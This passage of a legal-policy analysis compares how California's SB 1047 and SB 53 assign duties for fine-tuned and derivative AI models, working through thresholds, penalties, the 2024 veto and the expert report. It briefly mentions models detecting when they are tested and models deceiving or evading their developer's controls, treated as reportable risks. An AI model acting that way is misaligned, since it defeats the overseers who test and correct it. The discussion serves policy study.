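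The first developer's main duties before release would have remained in place for the same reason. It had to take reasonable care that the covered model itself didn't materially enable a critical harm, and it couldn't release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of that. Its tests also had to cover post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost.

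The gap would have been a bigger problem for copies that never left the developer's servers. The bill's rules on security, shutdown and incident reports applied to the covered model and to derivatives the developer controlled. Companies often run many lightly fine-tuned versions of one model for different customers. Read literally, the bill didn't require a company to be able to shut those versions down, even though it fully controlled them. The duty to make a model's actions traceable would have had the same gap.

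### Duties with and without control

The final text kept the July division between duties that ended with the first developer's control and duties that didn't. The following duties reached only derivatives "controlled by the developer," in addition to the covered model itself:

- **Cybersecurity:** protecting them against theft, misuse and unsafe modification.
- **Shutdown:** being able to stop them promptly.
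- **Supervision:** putting senior staff in charge of making sure that people who worked on them followed the protocol.
- **Incident reports:** telling the Attorney General within 72 hours about safety incidents that affected them.

These duties covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them:

- **Testing:** having a procedure to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and explaining how it dealt with later modifications.
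- **Safeguards:** taking reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.
- **Attribution:** taking reasonable care to make their actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible.
- **Release:** not making a model available if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.
- **Yearly statements:** assessing for the Attorney General what critical harms derivatives might reasonably cause, and whether the protocol might fail to prevent them.

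The bill didn't define control. A developer clearly controlled a copy on its own servers, but not one that a stranger had downloaded. A copy hosted by a cloud company under a contract that the developer could cancel with 90 days' notice would have been harder to classify.

Most of the second list concerns what a developer does before release, but the developer also had to reevaluate its safeguards each year. If researchers found a new way to make a published model dangerous, the developer might have had to take down the official download, because the ban applied to making a model available, not only to its first release.

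MLex reported that Wiener said developers weren't responsible once somebody had turned an open-source model into what was effectively a different one. The final text was less definite, because it kept the July requirement that the first developer's protocol consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model that was dangerous. That requirement covers more than heavy fine-tuning, since someone could also use a published model to generate training data for a new model or to write the software that trains it.

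This was a duty to plan and test, and it didn't make the first developer responsible for everything the new model did. But no clause relieved the first developer of responsibility when a fine-tuner crossed the threshold, so the Attorney General could still have argued that releasing the original model materially enabled the harm.

### Penalties and contracts

The state could collect a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation, only if the violation itself caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose a company tested its model thoroughly but forgot to publish its protocol, and the model later helped somebody commit an attack. The company would have violated the bill, but its failure to publish would not have caused the harm, so the Attorney General could probably have obtained only an order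 to publish.

For the smallest covered model, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million, or 2 percent of the $500 million minimum for property damage to count as a critical harm. Damages could have been much larger. The Attorney General could have sought compensation and, in cases of malice, oppression or fraud, punitive damages under California law. Gibson Dunn pointed out that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it. Victims could still have sued for negligence, because the bill left other laws in place.

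The same clause would have voided contract terms that waived this liability as well as terms that shifted it to users. Open-source licenses commonly disclaim all liability arising from the software's use. Such a disclaimer would not have protected a developer against a claim under SB 1047, though the rest of the license could have remained in force.

The clause would not have affected terms that restrict what users may do. A developer could still have prohibited weapons research in its license and sued a fine-tuner who ignored the prohibition. It could probably also have bought insurance, since an insurer doesn't take on liability in exchange for using the model. But the clause would have voided a business customer's promise to reimburse the developer for liability under the act, even if the customer had its own lawyers and wanted to accept the risk.

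The bill would also have required courts to hold a company and its affiliates jointly liable if the company had deliberately and unreasonably arranged those affiliates to limit its liability, and the arrangement would have prevented the state from collecting. The rule would most obviously have applied to a company that released its weights through a subsidiary with no assets.

### A $300 fine-tune and a blackout

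Suppose a company trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost of $200 million and publishes the weights. A hobbyist spends $300 on $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, then posts the result. A criminal group uses that version to plan a cyberattack in precise detail, and the resulting blackout causes $600 million of damage.

The hobbyist isn't a developer under SB 1047, and so hasn't violated any of a developer's duties. Under ordinary law, victims could still sue for negligence, and prosecutors could bring charges if the hobbyist knew what the group was planning, but neither is likely to recover $600 million.

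The first developer's responsibility depends first on what its release contributed. The fine-tuning used less than one part in 600,000 of the original compute, so the group couldn't have built the model itself. The company might still win on causation by showing that an ordinary person could have found the attack plan elsewhere, or that a freely available model below the threshold would have produced an equally good plan. Arguing that the hobbyist's copy isn't a derivative wouldn't help the company much, because it published the covered model that the hobbyist copied.

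The Attorney General would also have to prove that the company violated the bill, and the same blackout could follow from very different conduct:

- **The company tested only the model as released.** It saw the model refuse every request for help with an attack, and stopped there. Its protocol had to address fine-tuning, and a realistic trial would have cost about $300 in computing power, plus the staff time to run it. This would be hard to defend as reasonable care.
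- **The company removed the refusals itself and found that the model could plan attacks on power grids.** It published the weights anyway. Unless it had some other effective safeguard, it probably violated the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk.
- **The company removed the refusals, hired experts to look for dangerous abilities and found none.** A year later, somebody discovered a better way of getting the model to plan attacks. The company has a strong defense, particularly if its tests were as good as those of comparable developers.

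In the first two cases, the penalty for a first violation could reach $20 million, and the state could also seek damages for the blackout. A license that made every user accept all liability wouldn't protect the company.

After the attack, the company would have no duty to shut down the hobbyist's copy or the one the criminals used, since it controlled neither. It arguably wouldn't have to report the attack, although a cautious company would, because the incident showed what the original model could be made to do. If the official download was still online, the company would have to decide whether keeping it available now posed an unreasonable risk.

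## The veto of September 2024 and the expert report that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, so no court ever had to interpret these rules. His message to the Senate doesn't mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open source, although Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* mentions the ten-million-dollar threshold.

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols were necessary, and that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when he wanted regulation to follow a system's actual risks. He thought that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill also didn't consider whether a system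 was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As a result, he argued, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

The complaint about size and cost is only partly right. Cost and compute determined which models developers had to test, but whether they could release those models depended on the risk. A developer could have released a billion-dollar model that proved harmless. The complaint is fairer about models below the threshold, which developers didn't have to test.

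### What the governor's reasons imply for modified models

Newsom drew no conclusions about fine-tuners, so anything his reasons imply for them is inference.

Take a model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is less than 1 percent of SB 1047's threshold. Fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens of virology would take $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and cost about $2.40. The bill gave nobody any duties for the result. If the same person had fine-tuned a covered model, its first developer would have had to consider that possibility before release. SB 1047 therefore did deal with specialized versions of large models, and Newsom's criticism applies to specialized versions of small ones.

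To cover those, legislators would have to give someone new duties. If they chose the fine-tuner, regulation could apply to fine-tuning that costs as little as $2.40, instead of starting at $10 million. If they chose the first developer, universities and startups that publish small models would be responsible for how strangers fine-tune them. Open-source advocates had already objected to such responsibility for developers with much more money. Legislators could limit these problems by covering only certain subjects, such as models trained on pathogen data, but they would still be regulating some cheap fine-tuning that SB 1047 did not cover.

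Newsom's point about deployment implies a different change, which would move duties toward whoever puts a model to use. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records and uses it to decide who sees a doctor first would meet all three of his criteria. It is also sensible to hold the hospital responsible, because it chose the use, controls its copy of the model and can carry insurance. The company that published the original weights might then have no duties.

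But this works badly for SB 1047's critical harms. If a criminal group fine-tunes a model to attack a power grid, the group is the deployer, and it is already breaking the law. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued, as Bengio had, that the law has to apply before the developer publishes the weights. He also warned the bill's opponents that they might regret getting rules on use instead, since these tend to grow into long lists of what an AI system must and mustn't do. He thought such rules would also cover publishers of open models, because they make a system available in California.

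Mowshowitz also rejected Newsom's complaint about "basic functions", arguing that the bill regulated whether a model was safe to release, not what people did with it. He was right about most fine-tuners, who had no duties under the bill. But a bank that spent $40 million fine-tuning a covered model to answer mortgage questions could have become a developer with the full set of duties, and in that case the complaint would have been reasonable.

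### Wiener's answer

Like the governor, Wiener didn't discuss fine-tuning or open source in his reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarized the criticisms as a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far." He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd," since leading AI researchers had helped write it. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill, and that the veto left companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

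He responded similarly to the charge that the risks were hypothetical. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier. The day after the veto, he said in a Bloomberg interview, *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue Not Going Away* (2024), that legislators would "get the job done."

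Wiener's best point is about timing. The legislature had amended the bill repeatedly over the spring and summer, and a governor who thought it covered too few models could have asked for broader coverage then. But broader coverage would have made the bill harder to pass. Newsom also objected to compute thresholds, which were the basis of the bill, so one more amendment might not have satisfied him.

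### Whether open-source lobbying changed the outcome

The best evidence that it did is what Newsom said on September 17, twelve days before the veto, at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said he was worried about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community," according to Fortune (2024). At the same event, he also said he wanted to keep California's lead in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He felt a responsibility to address the more extreme risks as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

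Opponents had been making the open-source argument directly to Newsom. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment. Its list of signatories is dated September 16, the day before Newsom spoke, with the year misprinted as 2023. Newsom's use of the phrase "chilling effect" is weak evidence that he drew on the letter, because people say it about almost any regulation.

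The veto message resembles a letter that members of Congress had sent on August 15. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they complained that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and praised other bills for tackling misinformation and deepfakes.

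Opponents also had access to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece against the veto, reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. After the veto, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute." In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng credited several campaigners with helping to defeat the bill, including Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But campaigners who have just won have a motive to think they made the difference. Andreessen Horowitz also had financial reasons to oppose the bill, as well as an interest in open models.

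Mowshowitz didn't believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He thought Newsom had worried about industry, given in to lobbying or considered his own presidential prospects, and he found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who believed even part of the veto message. He noted that Newsom had worried in September that the bill would hurt small players, then vetoed it partly because it exempted small models. These positions are hard to reconcile, but they don't show which concern led to the veto. The evidence shows that Newsom heard the open-source argument and repeated it, but not whether he would have signed the bill without it.

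### A report that took no side on the bill

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that three academics and policy experts would help the state develop rules for AI. They were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

In a December update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) said its leaders were writing as scholars and not for their institutions. Bengio, who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft. The group received more than 60 responses after publishing the draft in March 2025, with academics, businesses and nonprofit groups each sending at least a quarter of them. The final report of June 2025, by Bommasani and colleagues, argues neither for nor against any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach,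 in which developers publish information about their models and outsiders check it.

Newsom had asked for evidence about where AI was heading, and the group found that some risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. DeepSeek's R1, a model from China, showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less compute than before, which supports Newsom's worry about smaller models. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone could fine-tune it.

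### Thresholds, and a footnote about derivatives

Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone to decide whom a law covers. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, but it doesn't reflect how widely a model is used, and any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as training methods improve. They thought compute might work best as a simple first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. SB 1047 had used compute in much this way. Their account of the bill mentions its $100 million cost test but not its compute or fine-tuning thresholds.

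The expert report compared four properties that a threshold could be based on and stressed that a developer learns some of them much later than others. It didn't apply the comparison to modified models, but doing so shows how hard it is to find a good threshold for fine-tuning.

| Basis | When a developer can know it | Likely effect on fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's size | Before training | Exempts a hobbyist who removes refusals; may cover a large company that fine-tunes a harmless chatbot |
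| Cost or compute | Before training | Exempts cheap fine-tuning, however dangerous the copy |
| Results of risk tests | After training | Covers a dangerous copy, but only if somebody tests it |
| Number of users or other impact | After release | Covers popular copies; misses one that five criminals use in private |

Test results are the criterion that best tracks how dangerous a model is, and the closest to the "actual risks" that Newsom wanted to regulate. But fine-tuners would have to run the tests before knowing whether the law applied to them, and a hobbyist probably couldn't. The alternative is for the original developer to test likely modifications before release, as SB 1047 required.

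The group also warned that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, makes compute harder to count. The new model can gain much of the original's ability without anyone modifying the original's weights, so a threshold for fine-tuning might not cover it.

The report's only direct advice on modified models is in a footnote, where the group suggested that policymakers might want different obligations for the original developer and for "an entity downstream that modifies the model." They called it "essential" to address derivative models if rules are to be proportionate. Their list of revisions shows that they added material on derivatives after the March draft. But they didn't address the questions that California's legislators had spent most of 2024 trying to answer: how to divide the obligations, how much fine-tuning should shift them, and whether the first developer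 should keep any afterward.

### Open weights and copies that nobody controls

Bommasani and colleagues gave a balanced but short account of open-weight models. They associated openness with innovation, competition, privacy and scientific research, and warned that malicious actors may find open models easier to misuse. They also found that open-weight developers were more transparent on average than their competitors. Many commenters on the draft raised the governance of open and closed models, which the group listed as outside the report's scope. The group also excluded specific downstream applications, so it didn't develop Newsom's idea of regulating by deployment.

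The group gave more useful advice on tracking models after release. It accepted that open-weight developers are poorly placed to do this, and suggested turning to the companies that host models, which could count downloads or users and publish regular reports. Hugging Face, for example, can see how often people download a fine-tuned copy from its site, while the original developer may not know the copy exists. Download counts wouldn't show what a copy can do, and they wouldn't include copies that people share privately.

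The report's proposal for adverse-event reporting could fill part of this gap. Hospitals and airlines already report dangerous incidents to the government so that others can learn from them. For AI, the group suggested that reporting might be mandatory for developers and voluntary for downstream users, starting with a narrow list of harms. SB 1047's reporting duty had covered only copies the developer controlled. Under the group's scheme, a company that found criminals using a fine-tuned model could report the misuse even if neither it nor the original developer controlled the copy.

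It's unclear whether a fine-tuner would count as a developer, who must report incidents, or as a user, who may choose to. The group also suggested that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. That exemption would work poorly for modified models, because the original developer's tests are least informative about changes it didn't anticipate, and regulators would most need to hear about incidents involving those changes.

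The group gave several reasons not to rely too heavily on testing before release. Evaluation methods were "nascent and ad hoc," and evaluators had few techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. There was evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, so tests might underestimate the harm models could cause in ordinary use. Developers alone couldn't fully understand their models' risks, so the group wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test those models.

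All of this applies with more force to modified models, because a fine-tuner can change the model after testing ends. The group didn't discuss fine-tuning that removes safeguards, or whether developers should try it before release. In its recommendation on marginal risk, the group compared AI models with earlier technologies such as search engines, whereas Foster's marginal test measured the difference a particular release made. Under the group's comparison, a developer couldn't excuse releasing a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one already available. But the recommendation doesn't settle how much of the added risk belongs to the first developer once somebody else has modified the model.

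The group also didn't propose a rule on liability. It pointed out that when legislators don't act, courts apply ordinary tort, criminal and contract law to new technologies. Its example was the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988 and then couldn't stop it. The program infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, and Morris was convicted under a computer crime law. But Morris had written the program himself, so the court didn't have to decide how much blame belongs to someone who supplies most of a program that another person releases.

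## SB 53: how the 2025 law treats modified models

SB 53 largely leaves open who is responsible for a modified model. Frontier developers have to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and report certain disasters to the state, but they decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), never uses the word "derivative" and mentions fine-tuning only once, in the rule for counting computing power.

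### What counts toward the threshold

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. The total includes computation from the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model."

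Suppose a company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then uses another $3 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they total $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the model is a frontier model. Counting both stages together closes the loophole that SB 1047's early drafts left for companies that split their training.

SB 53 has no cost test, so more companies will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Instead, it separates developers by revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the law's civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about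 catastrophic risk and respect the law's whistleblower protections.

### Is a fine-tuner a frontier developer?

Suppose a hobbyist spends $300 fine-tuning a published frontier model. The finished copy took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, but the hobbyist supplied only about three millionths of that. Whether the hobbyist is a frontier developer depends on whose computing power the law counts.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a fine-tuner must count the computing power used for the base model toward the threshold, and thought the statute "seems to say yes." He gave the example of Airbnb, a travel company that uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service and the total computing power exceeded the threshold.

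*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, took the opposite view, that companies have no obligations when they fine-tune someone else's model. It cited the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold, and reasoned that a fine-tuner hasn't used the computing power that the first developer paid for. A reader disputed this in the comments, asking why the original training run wouldn't count, since the statute expressly includes it.

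Legal summaries tend to blur whose modifications count toward the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts modifications "applied to the model," and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) counts "subsequent modifications to the foundation model." Both omit the words "the developer applies." JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, tells readers that they are frontier developers if they train a model whose cumulative total passes the threshold, which would seem to include the hobbyist.

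The better reading is that the law doesn't cover a small fine-tuner. The rule about modifications determines how much computing power went into a model, while the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much a particular person used. If the model's total settled both questions, the words about the person's own use would matter only for someone who had started training but not finished. That argument isn't conclusive, but other evidence supports it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a frontier developer as someone with "access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold." The legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. And a company knows how much computing power it has used itself, but may not know how much went into the model it is modifying. Curl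 pointed out that Alibaba, for example, hasn't disclosed how much it used to train Qwen.

A court could still disagree, because SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally. The table shows what depends on the answer, assuming each company starts with a published frontier model and the result is still a foundation model.

| Fine-tuner | If the model's total counts | If only the fine-tuner's own computing counts |
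|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who spends $300 | Frontier developer, with the basic duties and no civil penalties | Not covered |
| Startup that adds $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Frontier developer, with the basic duties and no civil penalties | Not covered |
| Retailer with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tunes lightly | Large frontier developer, with every duty | Not covered |
| Company that adds $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

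The dispute therefore matters most to large companies that adapt other developers' models. On the better reading, SB 53 effectively sets the fine-tuning threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than three times SB 1047's threshold of $3 \times 10^{25}$.

That reading leaves a gap when companies build on each other's models. If one company publishes a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and another adds the same amount, the result has $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of training, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. With $n$ companies working in succession, the total could approach $n \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

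Curl had a similar worry that companies such as Cursor, which makes software for programmers, could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models and still offer models near the frontier. Cursor has since built a prominent product this way. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor continued the model's training on a large dataset of code and then used reinforcement learning. The statute counts both kinds of modification.

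Besides computing power, the definition of a foundation model could also keep the law from covering such a model. The Decoder described Composer 2 as a code-only model, and a model designed only to write code may not be "designed for generality of output." If it isn't, it is no longer a foundation model and can't be a frontier model, however much training it receives. A company could make the same argument about a copy it had fine-tuned only for virology. The counterargument would be that the underlying model is still general and that specializing it doesn't erase its other abilities.

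Curl proposed counting all the compute used to train a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI business. That would cover Google and exclude Airbnb, but it would also exclude a hobbyist who removed a dangerous model's refusals. He suggested that the state's Department of Technology could make the change, but the department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to enact.

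He also thought the department might need to count a "teacher" model's computing power toward any "student" model distilled from it. The current text is hard to read that way, because the student is a separate model, not a modified version of the teacher. A company that trained a teacher with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would be a frontier developer, but if it released only a student trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the student.

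### Duties that involve modified models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." The basic report lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

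*More on SB 53* asked whose modifications the bill covered. If a stranger alters a downloaded model, the original developer may never find out, and the post warned that the developer might be fined anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations shared this concern. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, they asked for a statement that a developer's duties don't extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties," but the legislature passed the bill without one.

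They already have most of what they wanted, because the duty to report depends on deploying a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." If a stranger posts an altered copy, the stranger is deploying it, not the original developer. The concern is more realistic for fine-tuning services, where the developer alters the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the result.

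Whether such a copy is "substantially modified" depends largely on the developer. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk and how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each can choose its own criterion, such as an amount of computing power, a rise in test scores or a new ability, whereas SB 1047's drafters spent months looking for one number that would suit every developer. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a criterion.

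Publishing weights also counts as deployment, so an open-weight release requires a transparency report. The law makes an exception for giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. That would cover outside testers and perhaps a partner that helps with training, but probably not a public download.

The framework must also explain how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer. This provision no longer applies to a model's weights once the developer has published them.

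#### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

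- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, and a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a published model's refusals. A large developer's framework arguably should address that risk. But this is an inference from the definitions, because SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's proposed requirement that a developer's safety protocol address later modifications.

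Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first is for the federal government's lawful activities. The second covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Foster's developer A, whose safe model someone combined with a dangerous one, would therefore still have a defense. The third covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model." SB 1047 would have let a company point to a smaller open-weight model that gave the same instructions. SB 53 doesn't allow this, because models of any size can be foundation models.

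#### Incident reports

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

One type of incident occurs when someone accesses or modifies a model's weights without authorization, or steals them, and death or injury results. This clause fits stolen weights better than published ones, since an open license usually authorizes modification. If the license prohibited weapons work, a developer might have to decide whether fine-tuning for that purpose was unauthorized.

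Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, regardless of authorization. SB 1047 limited incident reports to copies the developer controlled, but SB 53 has no such limit. An open-weight developer may therefore have to report a catastrophe that somebody caused with a modified copy. The developer could argue that the copy wasn't one of "its" frontier models, but that argument would be weak if the developer's release had materially contributed to the harm.

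The remaining types of incident are a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception counts as an incident even if no one is hurt.

### What replaced SB 1047's duties

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified copies | A legal category for derivatives | No separate category |
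| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | At $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP costing more than $10 million | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP of its own, on the better reading |
| Testing | Had to address later modifications | Large developers describe their own methods |
| Security | Protect the model and the copies the developer controlled | Large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights |
| Shutdown | Required for the model and copies the developer controlled | No duty |
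| Release | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Large developers describe how they review risks before deployment |
| Tracing a model's actions | Reasonable care required | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No duty, but large developers disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| Contracts that shift liability to users | Void | No rule |
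| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach." An earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but the legislature removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty.

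SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but it does not ban risky releases. If a company promises not to release a model that fails a certain test and then releases it anyway, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. However, the company can change its promise and release the model without waiting, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The penalties are also small, since the maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

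Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" safety commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Anthropic supported the bill for a similar reason, arguing that competition might otherwise tempt companies to weaken their safety programs. The law therefore has some value even though companies write their own safety frameworks. For open-weight models, that value depends largely on whether the frameworks cover modification. A framework built around monitoring customers would do little about downloaded copies, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to add anything for them.

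Under the rule against misleading statements, a developer would break the law if it fine-tuned away its model's refusals, found that the model could then help make a nerve agent, and told the public that the risk was negligible. A developer that disclosed the finding and published the weights anyway would violate SB 53 only if the release broke its own framework.

SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes, but it leaves existing legal duties in place, so victims can still sue for negligence. Another 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending such a case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 applies to both original developers and fine-tuners, but victims still have to prove their case.

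California also tried a more direct rule in its AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires AI companies to label generated images, video and audio. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, reproduces the original text. That text gave a company 96 hours to revoke a license after learning that the licensee had modified its system so that it could no longer add the labels. SB 53 has no equivalent for a developer that learns of a dangerous copy. The state amended the labeling law in September 2026 through SB 1000, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

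### The $300 fine-tune under SB 53

In the earlier example, criminals used a hobbyist's $300 fine-tune to plan a cyberattack that caused a blackout and $600 million of damage. We assume here that the company that published the original model has more than $500 million in revenue.

The hobbyist has no duties under the better reading of SB 53. The company had to publish a framework and a transparency report before or at release. Testing only the model as released broke SB 53 only if the company had promised more testing in its framework. If the company removed the refusals itself and found that the model could plan attacks on power grids, SB 1047 would probably have prohibited the release. SB 53 prohibits it only indirectly, if the company's framework does.

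The blackout itself wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The damage is below $1 billion, and people planned and directed the attack, whereas the definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Even $5 billion of damage wouldn't make it count if people had remained in charge. The company wouldn't have to report the blackout unless someone died or was injured in a way that made another category apply.

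If the criminals had instead used the altered model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the company would probably have to report the attack within 15 days of discovering it. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, misleading the public or breaking its framework, but not simply for publishing a model that somebody made dangerous. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused such an attack could have cost the company $20 million, plus damages.

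SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to a company with less than $500 million in revenue, even if it spent $200 million of investors' money on training. Such a company would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident, though the Attorney General might try to enforce those duties through California's general law against unlawful business practices.

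### The law in 2026

A month after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as the state prepared to enforce its new AI laws.

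It is uncertain how many open-weight models the law covers, if any. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claims that no current model passes $10^{26}$ FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The gap can't be that large, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already reached more than a third of the threshold in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that some later closed models, including xAI's Grok 3, passed $10^{26}$.

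Other well-known open-weight models used much less. DeepSeek's R1 is based on a model that uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the original training took about

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

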